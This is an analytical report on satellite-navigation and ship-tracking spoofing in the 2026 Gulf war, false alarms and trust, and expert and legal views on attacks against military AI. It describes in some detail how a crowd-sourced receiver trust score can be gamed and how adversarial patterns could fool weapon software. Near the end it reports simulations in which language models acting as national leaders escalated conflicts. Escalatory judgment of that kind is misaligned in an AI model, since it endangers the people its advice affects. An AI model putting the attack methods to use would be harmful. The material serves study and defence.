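The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Within a day, ships in the region appeared to be at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land, according to CNN's *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026). Several organisations have since counted the ships or incidents, including Starboard Maritime Intelligence, whose analysts spoke to The Insider for *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf*, and the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which issues security advice to merchant ships. The November figure comes from *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026).

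| Source of the count | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Windward | 28 February | More than 1,100 ships |
| Starboard | First days of the war | At least 1,000 ships |
| Lloyd's List Intelligence | 28 February to 3 March | 1,735 events on 655 ships |
| JMIC | 24 hours to 10 March | More than 600 events |
| Harding | November | Up to 1,000 ships a day |

These figures cannot be compared to show a trend. One ship can account for several events, and Lloyd's List Intelligence counted an average of about 2.6 per affected ship, each typically lasting three or four hours. Windward also counted more ships in one day than Lloyd's List Intelligence did in four days, so the two companies must define disruption differently or cover different waters.

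On 10 March, ships off the UAE seemed to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that MarineTraffic compared these tracks with the ships' reported headings and concluded the movements were not real. In May, about 120 ships appeared in a circle inland from Abu Dhabi, apparently travelling at nearly 50 knots. An analyst quoted in Rigzone's *Ship Signals Erratic as Hormuz Tensions Escalate* thought Gulf countries had probably switched on electronic defences after new Iranian missile and drone attacks.

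Most analysts explain the Gulf interference as a defence against drones and guided weapons. Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation told Hunt that jamming and spoofing are an easy way to defend against drones. Starboard's analysts thought that the UAE and Qatar might be responsible as well as Iran, and that the aim might be to disrupt satellite-guided weapons. This explanation is an inference, since governments rarely admit to jamming, but the timing in May supports it. Jamming works just as well against a missile that follows GPS coordinates by fixed rules as against one controlled by a learned policy, so its use is not evidence of whether anyone has studied an opponent's AI.

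The interference and the attacks on ships have also made the public record less complete. Some captains switch off their AIS transmitters to avoid being targeted. In its advisory of 24 September, JMIC (2026) expected ships in the Gulf of Oman to keep AIS on unless a security threat prevented it. The same advisory reports that independent tracking data showed single-digit numbers of ships in both directions through the Strait of Hormuz, while US naval data showed about 30 crossings a day. Even if the tracking data showed nine ships a day each way, it missed about 12 of the 30 crossings. Switched-off transmitters probably account for much of the difference.

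Companies that sell tracking data try to remove false positions, and the energy analytics firm Kpler has introduced extra monitoring to filter out errors. But even an accurate filter can leave many false tracks when they greatly outnumber real ones. Suppose the data shows 600 false crossings and 30 real ones, and a filter removes 95 percent of the false crossings but also 5 percent of the real ones. It leaves 30 false crossings and about 28 real ones, so more than half of the remaining crossings are false.

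### Jamming and an air ambulance crash

In May 2026, an air ambulance struck a mountain in New Mexico at night, killing two pilots and two flight nurses. The pilots had reported a GPS failure, and the US military was jamming GPS in the area at the time. *NTSB releases preliminary findings about Trans Aero MedEvac crash* (Cuenca, 2026) describes the jamming as a potential factor. *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain* (RNTF, 2026) argues that it must have been a factor, if only because it complicated the flight, but acknowledges that the US National Transportation Safety Board has not named it as the cause.

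This jamming was probably meant to protect civilian aircraft. According to the Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash*, some tests at the nearby White Sands range involve spoofed GPS signals. Humphreys, who has taken part in tests there, says the Army surrounded the range with powerful jammers so that these false signals would not mislead passing aircraft. He thinks the air ambulance probably flew into this "cover jamming".

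The arrangement has a logic, because a receiver that loses its signal usually alerts the pilot, while one that accepts a false signal may show a wrong position without warning. But pilots who lose GPS at night near mountains have more work and less information. If Humphreys is right, a safety measure for a weapons test affected the uninvolved people it was meant to protect.

### No public case of an attack on a learned model

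None of these cases shows that anyone falsified civilian signals to probe or mislead a learned model. The smugglers' invented voyages come closest to misleading one, and the false warship tracks to probing one, but there is no public evidence that the people responsible in either case intended to target a model. AI contributed to the US military nearly boarding a Chinese merchant ship, but that error involved no attack.

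Probing would probably look different from the interference in the Gulf. A defender trying to stop missiles has reason to cover a wide area and to start when they expect an attack. Someone probing a system would change one thing at a time, repeat it, and keep an observer nearby to record the response. In AIS archives, this might appear as the same fake ship approaching a naval base from several directions over a few weeks. Investigators could search for this pattern, but they would still have to show that someone was watching and that a model, rather than an officer, had responded.

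### Signatures, independent checks and backups

One defence is authentication, in which the sender attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the receiver checks the code to verify where the message came from. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered this service to the public since July 2025, for receivers that support it. The ordinary civilian GPS signal has no equivalent. Authentication does not stop jamming, and it gives only partial protection against an attacker who records genuine signals and replays them late.

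New protections will take time to reach aircraft. Humphreys says certified aviation equipment still depends heavily on a single GPS frequency, and he blames a slow and conservative approval process. Bergman believes AIS can be fixed, but Humphreys argues that a secure version would mean replacing hundreds of thousands of radios at sea, at enormous cost.

Digital signatures would also solve only part of the problem with AIS and ADS-B. They could stop an impostor from using another ship's name, but a crew could still sign a false position, either deliberately or because its GPS receiver had been spoofed.

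Independent measurements can catch these cases. Radio signals travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second. If a ship claims to be 30 kilometres closer to one coastal station than to another, its signal should reach the closer station 100 millionths of a second earlier. A different gap means the transmitter is somewhere else. The Irregular Warfare Initiative lists this method alongside radar and satellite images, but notes that investigators mainly use such checks on ships they already suspect. Timing also would not work on reports inserted directly into a website's data, as may have happened with the false warships, because there is no radio signal to measure.

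Satellites can find ships that report nothing. According to the European Space Agency, researchers using radar images and AI found that about 75 percent of industrial fishing vessels do not appear in public tracking data. Such surveys are already in use, but they help people studying ship traffic more than they help an officer who needs to know immediately what is ahead.

An uncrewed vessel needs onboard checks. Ocean News & Technology's *All Eyes on the Water* recommends sensor fusion and promotes a commercial camera system for this purpose, but concedes that fog, heavy rain and rough seas reduce what cameras can see.

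The British government wants the International Maritime Organization to approve eLoran, which works without satellites, for use in ships' electronic navigation systems. eLoran uses powerful transmitters on land, so its signals are much harder to drown out than satellite signals. The Conversation's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* proposes using existing communications satellites and mobile phone masts. Manufacturers also sell antennas that resist jamming, such as Raytheon UK's Landshield.

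Crews in the Gulf cannot wait for new international standards. In March 2026, an EU maritime security centre advised them to rely more on radar and on what they could see. Harding reports that by November, international shipping companies were retraining their crews in traditional navigation.

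## Evidence on whether false data reduces trust in sensor networks

A shipping company may retrain its crews in traditional navigation because it has lost trust in GNSS, or because it trusts GNSS as much as before but wants a backup for ships that pass through the Gulf. The retraining alone can't show which explanation is right.

Researchers ask people about trust in questionnaires and infer reliance from behaviour, such as whether people obey an alert, how long they take, how often they consult a backup, and whether they switch a system off. Behaviour is more concrete than a rating on a five-point scale, but it often has several explanations. A pilot who reacts slowly to a warning may doubt it, be tired, or be following advice.

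OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers and other specialists, recommends that pilots take a few seconds, perhaps five, to evaluate a ground proximity alert instead of reacting by reflex. It makes an exception for the warning system's basic alerts, which pilots should follow without delay. The system tells pilots to pull up when the aircraft gets too close to terrain. Its basic alerts use a radio altimeter, which measures height with radio waves. Its newer "look-ahead" alerts rely on GPS, so spoofing can set them off even at cruising altitude.

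A pilot who does both is justifiably cautious, because only the look-ahead alerts have become less reliable. A pilot who ignored both kinds would have lost trust in alerts that still work. A researcher who measured only response times might record both pilots as distrustful. To tell them apart, the researcher would need to know how often each kind of alert is wrong.

### A checker for 10,000 ship tracks

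Suppose a coastguard receives 10,000 ship tracks, and a program checks them for falsification. It flags 90 percent of the false tracks and, by mistake, 2 percent of the true ones. If those rates stay the same while the share of false tracks rises, the program's flags become more trustworthy and the unflagged tracks become less so.

| | 1 percent of tracks false | 10 percent of tracks false |
|---|---|---|
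| False tracks | 100 | 1,000 |
| False tracks flagged | 90 | 900 |
| True tracks flagged | 198 | 180 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 90 of 288 (31%) | 900 of 1,080 (83%) |
| False tracks not flagged | 10 | 100 |
| Share of unflagged tracks that are false | 10 of 9,712 (0.1%) | 100 of 8,920 (1.1%) |

The checker performs equally well in both columns. When false tracks are rare, most flags are mistakes because there are so many true tracks to flag wrongly. When false tracks are common, most flags are correct, but an unflagged track is about 11 times as likely to be false as when they are rare. Users would then be right to trust flags more and unflagged tracks less. These two changes might cancel out in a questionnaire that asked for a single rating of the whole system.

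Ignoring an alarm can also be reasonable. Suppose that catching a false track is worth three times the cost of sending a patrol boat to look. In the first column, the average benefit of responding to a flag is 0.31 × 3 ≈ 0.94 times the cost, so responding isn't quite worthwhile. In the second, the benefit is 2.5 times the cost. A coastguard may therefore start responding to flags without changing its opinion of the checker.

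More false tracks go unflagged if the people who create them learn how the checker detects them. If it catches only half of the false tracks in the second column, 500 of the 9,320 unflagged tracks are false, or 5.4 percent. In an opinion article for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks argues that this kind of corruption is the main danger of attacks on military AI. He writes that people can easily recognise many of the errors that fool a program, but only if they see the evidence. They may never see it when software on the sensor passes on only what it classifies as unusual.

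### Crying wolf

In the "cry wolf" effect, false alarms make people respond to real ones more slowly or not at all. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for this effect in radar records of real flights. The study examined 497 conflict alerts, which warn controllers that two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. It recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course and how quickly, and whether the aircraft came too close.

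Of all the alerts, 47 percent were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore true ones more often or respond to them later, and the aircraft they handled did not come too close to each other more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded, which suggests they were watching the traffic themselves and used the alert as a backup. However, Wickens and colleagues compared only five facilities, with about 50 true alerts each on average, so they could have missed a small effect.

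Other measurements of the same kind of alert give very different false-alarm rates. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts between airports and 44 percent of those near airports were nuisances, based partly on how often controllers responded. Using responses is a sensible way to find unneeded alerts, but it makes it hard to tell them from real alerts that controllers ignored.

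In the most extreme case, experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from an 11-month period in West African airspace and judged 313 of them false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) warns that controllers might disregard alerts after so many false ones, particularly when a false alert sounds the same as other alarms. A controller who assumed each alert was false would have been right more than 99 percent of the time, but the two real conflicts would have been no less dangerous.

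Tornado warnings provide the best-known evidence that false alarms do harm. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter used regional differences in false-alarm rates across the United States in a statistical model of deaths and injuries from tornadoes since 1986. Casualties were higher where recent false alarms had been more common. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters now require stronger evidence before they issue a warning. This reduces false alarms, but forecasters also miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that he sees merit in fewer false alarms despite those risks.

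Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not measure trust. Some victims may have ignored a warning, while others may never have heard it or had nowhere to shelter. Later research on false alarms and tornado warnings has had mixed results. People disagree about what counts as a false alarm, and the false alarm rate in their county may affect how they respond even if they don't know what it is, so a questionnaire could miss the effect.

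People may also ignore alerts because they are sensibly dividing their attention between tasks. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a task similar to steering an aircraft while watching a traffic display for possible collisions. As false alerts became more common, they obeyed fewer alerts and did better at the steering task. Each false alert they ignored left more time for steering.

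These results are less contradictory than they seem. The controllers had a radar picture that let them judge a conflict for themselves. Most people who hear a tornado siren have no such way to check it, and they lose time if they take shelter for nothing. If this explanation is right, false data should do most harm to users who have no independent check, such as the crew of a small fishing boat without radar. None of these studies tested that directly.

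### Thirty pilots and three kinds of false signal

Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Safety vs. Security*, measured trust and behaviour together. They recruited 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 to fly a simulator. After a practice flight, each pilot flew three more, with a different false signal on each:

- ground proximity warnings just before landing;
- up to ten collision warnings about aircraft that did not exist;
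- a false glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway.

| False signal | Pilots who felt at least some distrust | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ground proximity warning | 29 of 30 | 20 abandoned the first landing; 12 switched the system off at some point |
| Collision warning | 29 of 30 | 26 reduced the alert level, including 11 who ended on standby, which gives no warnings |
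| Glideslope | 23 of 30 | 26 abandoned the first landing |

Pilots obeyed an average of four or five collision-avoidance instructions before switching to a lower alert level, which still announced nearby traffic but no longer told them to climb or descend. Those who then switched the system to standby typically did so after about three more announcements. An attacker who caused enough false alarms could therefore get pilots to disable a working safety system.

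Three pilots suspected that the collision warnings were false but kept the system at full sensitivity and followed its instructions, because they thought lowering the sensitivity was too risky. They had lost trust in the system, but a study that recorded only whether they followed its instructions would have counted them as trusting it.

The false glideslope produced more selective distrust. Of the 26 pilots who abandoned the landing, 25 said they would not trust the glideslope on a second approach. But eight of the 26 kept using the same landing system's sideways guidance because they had worked out that only the vertical part was wrong. Nine switched to a GPS-based approach, which was reasonable in the simulator but would be a poor choice near an airport where somebody was also spoofing GPS.

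The pilots knew that the study concerned cyberattacks, so they may have been quicker to suspect a false signal than they would be at work. They also flew without a second pilot. Nearly all said they would act the same way in a real aircraft, but their interviewer was the person who ran the experiment. Most importantly, the experiment did not follow the false alarms with a genuine warning, so it shows that false alarms led pilots to switch off protection but not how they would then have responded to real terrain.

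### What crews say has changed

Spoofing has since given many crews similar experiences on ordinary flights. OPSGROUP surveyed 1,997 people, nearly all of them pilots, and 74 percent had experienced spoofing. About 70 percent had very high or extreme concern about its effect on flight safety. Respondents volunteered, and those with a bad experience were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages do not describe pilots in general. Concern about safety is also not the same as distrust. OPSGROUP also asked whether spoofing had reduced trust in the aircraft and its systems, but the report's written findings give no percentage for that question.

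OPSGROUP is more definite about ground proximity warnings. It concludes that crews already trust the system less, and that false warnings are now so common that crews treat warnings with suspicion and react late. It worries that they will take genuine warnings less seriously. This conclusion is based on incident reports and participants' judgement, not on measured response times. Some crews also switch off the look-ahead function at cruising altitude. The report's guidance allows this where the airline's procedures do, so in those cases it is evidence of planning more than of lost trust.

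Two years later, Ron Hay, the head of the international pilots' federation, still described lost trust as a possibility. According to ABC 17 News, he feared that pilots would become desensitised as false warnings came to seem normal. Press reports can sound more certain, as in The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025).

Some crews may now trust their instruments too much. After spoofing ends, a GPS receiver can look normal while it still holds false data, so OPSGROUP recommends avoiding landings that depend on GPS until crews are certain the receiver is working correctly. Many pilots also wrongly believe that disconnecting GPS from the flight computer protects the ground proximity system. Crews also described "spoofing fatigue", in which they meet interference so often that they stop reporting it. A fall in reports could mean either that interference has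 decreased or that more crews have stopped reporting it.

GPS interference mainly means extra work for controllers. One air traffic centre received 2,021 reports of interference in the first seven months of 2024. In 382 cases, or 19 percent, the aircraft could no longer navigate by itself and a controller had to give the crew headings to fly. These crews relied less on GPS because it had failed, regardless of whether they trusted it. Controllers also have to watch more closely for aircraft that drift off course or suddenly climb in response to a false warning.

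The Royal Institute of Navigation (2025) invited mariners to answer an anonymous survey. Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf* reports 271 responses, 212 of them from people who had experienced interference. Twenty-seven percent were not confident that their own systems could easily detect GNSS spoofing, and 36 percent had low confidence in detecting AIS spoofing. These answers concern the ability to notice false data rather than trust in the data, and a captain who had never doubted a position could give either answer.

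The size of the survey is uncertain. The institute's announcement, reproduced in RNTF's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026), mentions 300 captains and more than 100 other experts. But captains made up 57 percent of the 271 respondents, or about 154 people. Shipping Telegraph also gives a margin of error of 6 percent, which would be right for a random sample of this size but does not cover the bias from people choosing whether to answer.

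Two-thirds of the mariners wanted a warning before they entered an area of interference, and 35 percent wanted to be able to isolate GNSS from their other equipment. Both requests suggest that they expect to keep using GNSS, and they may have little choice. Ivana-Maria Carionni-Burnett, a captain who chairs the institute's maritime group, says traditional navigation can't solve the problem while GNSS receivers are "baked in" to a ship's critical systems. About half of the respondents had seen interference affect their radar, which crews in the Gulf were told to rely on more.

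### Distrust of a reading, a network or an institution

An officer who sees the ship's position jump inland will probably distrust that reading. If it happens every week, she may come to distrust GPS or AIS as a whole. She may also stop believing the authorities who run the network or issue warnings about it. A second instrument might be enough to settle doubts about one reading, and a separate network might settle doubts about GPS or AIS, but neither would restore her confidence in an authority she thought had misled her.

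Most of the evidence concerns trust in particular readings and pieces of equipment. Wickens and colleagues studied responses to individual alerts. Smith and colleagues also asked whether pilots would trust the affected system later in the flight, and some pilots blamed the ground transmitter and still trusted the aircraft. NBAA (2025), the American business aviation association, describes a fleet whose crews navigate over oceans with iPads that get their positions from handheld GPS units. When the aircraft's own GPS position suddenly jumped, the iPad still showed the aircraft on track. A crew that then relied on the iPad would be rejecting one receiver's reading while still trusting the satellites.

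The tornado study comes closer to assessing trust in an institution, because one national service issues the warnings, but casualty figures don't measure what people thought of the forecasters. The OPSGROUP report contains more direct complaints. Crews had received conflicting or incorrect instructions and sometimes invented their own procedures, and the report criticises much of the industry for responding slowly. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026) offers guidance to air traffic services, but that doesn't show that crews' confidence has recovered.

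There is also no good measurement of trust from before the interference began. Smith and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which aviation professionals knew that their radio systems were insecure but did not seem very worried that attacks could disrupt operations. The 2024 results contrast sharply with this, but the two surveys had different respondents and questions. Neither the pilots' survey nor the mariners' shows what passengers or other members of the public think. OPSGROUP attributes nearly all the spoofing to states in regional conflicts and found no attack aimed at a civilian aircraft, so its survey measures the side effects of electronic warfare and can't show whether attacks on learned models would affect trust differently.

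### Trust scores that programs assign

A sensor network can also keep its own record of which members to trust. Flightradar24 and the OpenSky Network collect aircraft broadcasts from cheap receivers that volunteers run. Smith and colleagues suggest comparing what different receivers heard, because an invented message may reach only some of the receivers that should have picked it up. A network could use such comparisons to give each receiver a score. One simple rule is

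score = (*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2),

where *g* is the number of reports that agreed with the rest of the network and *b* is the number that did not. A new receiver starts at 0.5. After 98 good reports it has a score of 0.99, and the network gives its reports almost full weight.

An attacker can build up this score with honest reports and then start sending false ones. Ten false reports would lower it only to 0.90. The network could give old reports less weight, for example by multiplying both counts by 0.9 before it adds each new report. A receiver with a long good record then scores about 0.92, and ten false reports lower its score to 0.37. But ten honest reports raise it back to 0.73, so an attacker can alternate between honest and false reports. The score of an honest receiver with a brief fault also falls quickly.

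Attackers can also use the score to exclude honest members. Suppose three honest receivers cover an airport, and an attacker adds four more, which report accurately until all seven score 0.92. The attacker's four then report an aircraft that does not exist. The weighted vote is 3.7 to 2.8 in favour of the false aircraft, so the network lowers the honest receivers' scores. If it excludes any receiver that scores below 0.5, it will remove all three after seven such votes.

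The network could prevent this by limiting the combined weight of receivers that may belong to one owner, or by including a few trusted receivers whose standing does not depend on votes. Both measures require somebody to decide whom to trust, so the network would again depend on an institution.

The scoring rule is also a decision model that outsiders can probe. An attacker could submit small errors from one receiver and watch the public map to see when the network stops using that receiver's reports, much as the drone's owners watch for the boat to turn. People who use the map see the aircraft but not the scores, so they would probably not notice, and they could keep trusting the map while the network excluded trustworthy receivers.

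## Expert assessments of escalation, attribution and law

Suppose the boat leaves its post one night and its operators ashore can't see why. The cause could be a software fault, a failed GPS receiver or interference by the drone's owners. If the two countries are already close to war, what the operators conclude may matter more than the boat's departure.

No public record describes a war that began this way, so experts study the danger through scenarios, interviews and workshops. They usually ask what would happen to strategic stability. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a study of military command, defines this as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage by force, whether by striking first or escalating a conflict.

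### RAND Europe's findings

The British Foreign Office commissioned a companion study, RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, published on 29 September 2026. It analyses five scenarios in which someone attacks AI used by armed forces or critical national infrastructure.

They found that AI can weaken a country's defence merely by seeming easy to fool. Even if the boat would hold its position, an opponent who expects it to leave has less reason to stay out of the strait, and an ally who expects the same has less reason to rely on it.

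RAND also concluded that attacks on AI may shift the balance between offence and defence towards the attacker. The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* gives two reasons: an attack often takes less expertise than building the system did, and making AI more robust often reduces its performance. The Go experiments give only mixed support to the first reason. The first attack on KataGo took little compute, but attacks on a program that kept retraining took far more compute than its defence.

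Cheaper tools also let groups other than states mount attacks, which lengthens the list of suspects after an incident.

The gravest finding concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Where conventional and nuclear forces share some of these, an attack on a conventional system could accidentally hit a nuclear one, and the victim might think the attacker was trying to disable its nuclear weapons.

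RAND also found that AI malfunctions without being attacked, so a victim may struggle to tell a fault from an attack or to identify the attacker. The escalation argument below depends on this finding.

### The Atlantic Council's workshop

The Atlantic Council conducted its study in three phases with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, which also funded the work. Researchers first reviewed open documents and interviewed experts. They then tested their assumptions at a closed workshop in Washington, under a rule that keeps speakers anonymous. Finally, they wrote future scenarios.

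The workshop considered a mass attack on the Baltic region by AI-enabled drones. Participants ranked seven possible responses by how far each would escalate the conflict. They tended to put diplomacy and electronic warfare first, followed by physical strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They saw economic sanctions as a slower tool. They thought a nuclear weapon designed to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse was the least likely and most escalatory response, and agreed that using one over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

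The Council concluded from this discussion that a state's response depends on the target, the damage and the casualties, and little on whether the attacker used AI. But it also concluded that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for misunderstanding.

The experts named four likely actions against military AI: blinding sensors, spreading confusing data, cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories. Only the spying would be likely to reveal how a model makes decisions, and the spy would learn this by theft, not by watching the system operate. The experts considered people the most vulnerable part of military AI, because attackers can trick them and people lose skills as machines take over their tasks.

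The Council's scenarios combine two uncertainties:

| | Opponents feel more threatened | Opponents do not feel more threatened |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives a real military advantage | "Brave new world": repeated escalation; the most dangerous case | "Guarded opportunism": familiar risks, more sabotage short of war; the most plausible case |
| AI gives no decisive advantage | "Minority report": exaggerated claims drive an arms race | "AI fatigue": the least likely case |

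### Where the two studies differ

The Council bases its claim that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability on a comparison with existing cyber risks. In the scenario it considers most plausible, good cyber security and reliable power supplies keep the problem manageable. RAND wants governments to treat attacks on AI as a threat to strategic stability as well as a technical problem. The European Leadership Network comes closer to contradicting the Council, arguing that AI systems are open to cyberattack in ways that traditional military platforms are not.

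The disagreement depends partly on the type of attack. The Council's claim fits familiar problems such as stolen files and severed cables well, but it fits less well when the attacker never touches the network. Cyber security would not stop the drone from flying low from the east or a Russian crew from painting stripes on a lorry. The Council could reply that deception in the open is much older than computers, but that would concede that good cyber security is not enough to manage it.

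The studies also give different advice about secrecy. The Council recommends hiding how sensitive AI works from adversaries and not disclosing the exact thresholds for retaliation. RAND recommends setting clear red lines and keeping communication channels with adversaries. Hiding how a model works makes it harder to probe, but an adversary who doesn't know the red lines may cross one while probing.

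### What scenarios and interviews can show

Planners can use scenarios to find chains of events they overlooked, such as a strike on a shared satellite that one side intends as conventional and the other sees as nuclear. Workshops can show which responses experienced people would consider and where they disagree.

Neither the scenarios nor the Council's ranking can measure how often such events happen. Even if four out of five scenarios ended in a dangerous misunderstanding, the real chance of one would not be 80 percent, because the scenarios were chosen to explore danger. The Council's ranking records what one group thought about one imagined attack, with no lives at stake. Because the participants are anonymous, outsiders cannot check whether a different group would have answered differently.

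The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025) acknowledges limits of time and secrecy in its workshop instructions and asks participants not to "fight the scenario". The request is sensible, since a group that spent all day disputing the premise would never discuss how to respond, but it means such a workshop does not test whether the premise is likely.

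### Deception and what commanders see

In January 2026, Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND published a study of four military contests, including hiding versus finding. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, they expect AI to improve finding because it can quickly combine data from many sensors. They also expect armed forces to respond with more sophisticated deception, some of it planned by AI, which would leave the outcome of that contest open. They describe the assessment as preliminary and recommend that the United States invest in deception.

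If they are right, commanders will receive more false data, and software will process much of it before a person sees it. David Danks warned in IEEE Spectrum about surveillance errors that people never see, and such errors could therefore also threaten stability. His extreme case is nuclear weapons. Even if only a human can order their use, that person may rely on a picture of the world that AI has assembled without supervision.

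Requiring the software to show its evidence would help, but Danks argues that this would rule out some models that may perform better, and that people may not have time to check the evidence in a crisis. He also expects attacks on these models to cause stranger errors than ordinary deception does, such as mistaking a turtle for a rifle. Such errors make the results harder for both sides to predict, but they could also help the victim by giving it a reason to suspect the machine before suspecting a real threat.

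### The escalation argument

The argument that probing could lead to fighting has four premises:

1. A probe is ambiguous.
2. The target's operators cannot tell a fault from an attack.
3. They assume hostility.
4. They respond with force or some other escalation.

A low pass in the strait could be a patrol, a test or the start of an attack. HCSS (2025), a Dutch research centre, warns that drones and AI-assisted targeting systems may read routine actions as hostile and set off a cycle of countermeasures. However, crews who see low passes every week learn to expect them, and a probe that nobody notices, such as filming the boat from a fishing vessel, cannot provoke anyone. The Atlantic Council wants NATO to be able to distinguish routine probing from preparation for a larger attack, which assumes that the two differ visibly.

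Telling a fault from an attack is harder. Three boats failing on one night would look like an attack, but if they all run the same software, one bad update could also be the cause. Investigators can often settle such questions from a machine's logs, as they did after the Uber accident, but perhaps not before a government has to decide what to do. Logs would help less after an attack on the boat's policy, because they would show only that the boat had followed it. The boat's habit is a fault whether or not the drone's owners meant to exploit it, so the logs alone cannot show what they intended.

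Operators who assume hostility may be ignoring how common faults are. Suppose that in a quiet year faults cause 20 unexplained turns and attacks cause one. An operator who blamed an enemy each time would be wrong 20 times out of 21. If attacks rose to 20 a year during a crisis, the same operator would be right half the time. Experience with faults is therefore a good reason to stay calm in peacetime, but a weaker one in a crisis, when a mistake would do the most harm.

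Even operators who suspect an attack can respond mildly. The workshop's participants favoured diplomacy and electronic warfare even in response to a lethal drone attack. The Council also cites wargames by Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022), in which attacks on large drones were less likely to lead to escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft. Luring an uncrewed boat would presumably provoke even less anger.

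Automated advice could make restraint less likely. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, acted as national decision-makers in a simulated world. All of them escalated, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Both studies used off-the-shelf models in simulations, so they do not show what a military system under human control would do.

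The argument needs all four steps. If each had a 50% chance of following from the one before, one probe in 16 would lead to escalation, but at 10% only one in 10,000 would. None of these studies measured the real rates, so they support the claim that probing could cause a crisis but not any estimate of how likely one is.

### Ruse or perfidy

International humanitarian law governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It has no specific rules on fooling AI, so Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, works out how its general rules would apply.

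The law allows ruses, which are deceptions such as camouflage and false information. A Harvard manual on air and missile warfare lists "false electronic, optical or acoustic means to deceive the enemy" among them. Stripes that hide a lorry from a detector would be a ruse. The law prohibits perfidy, which means gaining an enemy's trust by pretending to have legal protection, for instance as a civilian or a medic, and then betraying that trust.

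Soldiers could wear a pattern that makes an autonomous tank label them as Red Cross staff, then walk up to the tank and destroy it. One could call this perfidy because the tank acts for its owners. Kwik prefers the view that only a person can be deceived in the legal sense, since a machine just runs its program. He finds the case for perfidy stronger if a human operator cancels a strike because of the false label. A drawback of his reading is that the ban would protect least where weapons operate with the least supervision.

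The soldiers may also not know how the tank labelled them, only that it did not fire. This makes it hard to prove that they intended to abuse the Red Cross's protection.

Kwik is inclined to consider it lawful to use a pattern that makes a surveillance system detect dozens of imaginary civilians around a military target, because the ban on human shields exists to keep real civilians out of danger and the pattern involves none. He accepts that lawyers could reasonably argue the opposite.

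### When fooling a model is an attack

In a hypothetical case from the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), an army occupies a town and guards it with AI-controlled guns. Its enemy hands out toy turtles at the market, with a pattern that the guns' software misidentifies as a rifle. The guns kill dozens of people carrying the toys home.

A plastic turtle is not violent, but an attack in the legal sense is an act of violence. Lawyers met the same problem with cyberattacks, and many now look at the effects. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, counts an act as an attack if it foreseeably causes injury, death or physical damage. Kwik applies this test to five aims that someone might have in fooling a model:

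| Aim | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|
| Make a weapon fire on its own side | Yes |
| Make it fire on civilians | Yes, and unlawful |
| Make it waste fire on anything else | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Hide one's own forces from it | Usually no |
| Make it less accurate in general | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |

Hiding one's forces might still count under a broader definition that includes serious damage to an enemy's military operations.

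Whether the deception counts as an attack determines who must protect civilians. An attacker must check that the target is military, take precautions and call off the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. In the turtle case, these duties fall on the army that handed out the turtles, and that army broke the ban on attacking civilians. If the deception is not an attack, the weapon's owner remains the attacker and is responsible for what the weapon hits. The deceiver must still take constant care to spare civilians, but need not weigh the expected harm against the gain.

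When an enemy fools a weapon, its owner must still monitor it and intervene if it endangers civilians. But Kwik limits this responsibility to deceptions that the owner could have foreseen and identified.

Other experts shift less responsibility to the deceiver. Under the *Oslo Manual* (2020), a non-binding record of a group of experts' views, a hacker's responsibility depends on how much control he takes and for how long. Someone who only interferes with a weapon becomes responsible if he chooses its targets or intends it to fire indiscriminately. If he only foresees indiscriminate fire, the owner keeps the attacker's duties. Kwik thinks the deceiver should take on those duties in that case too, because even a careful owner may be unable to spot the deception in time.

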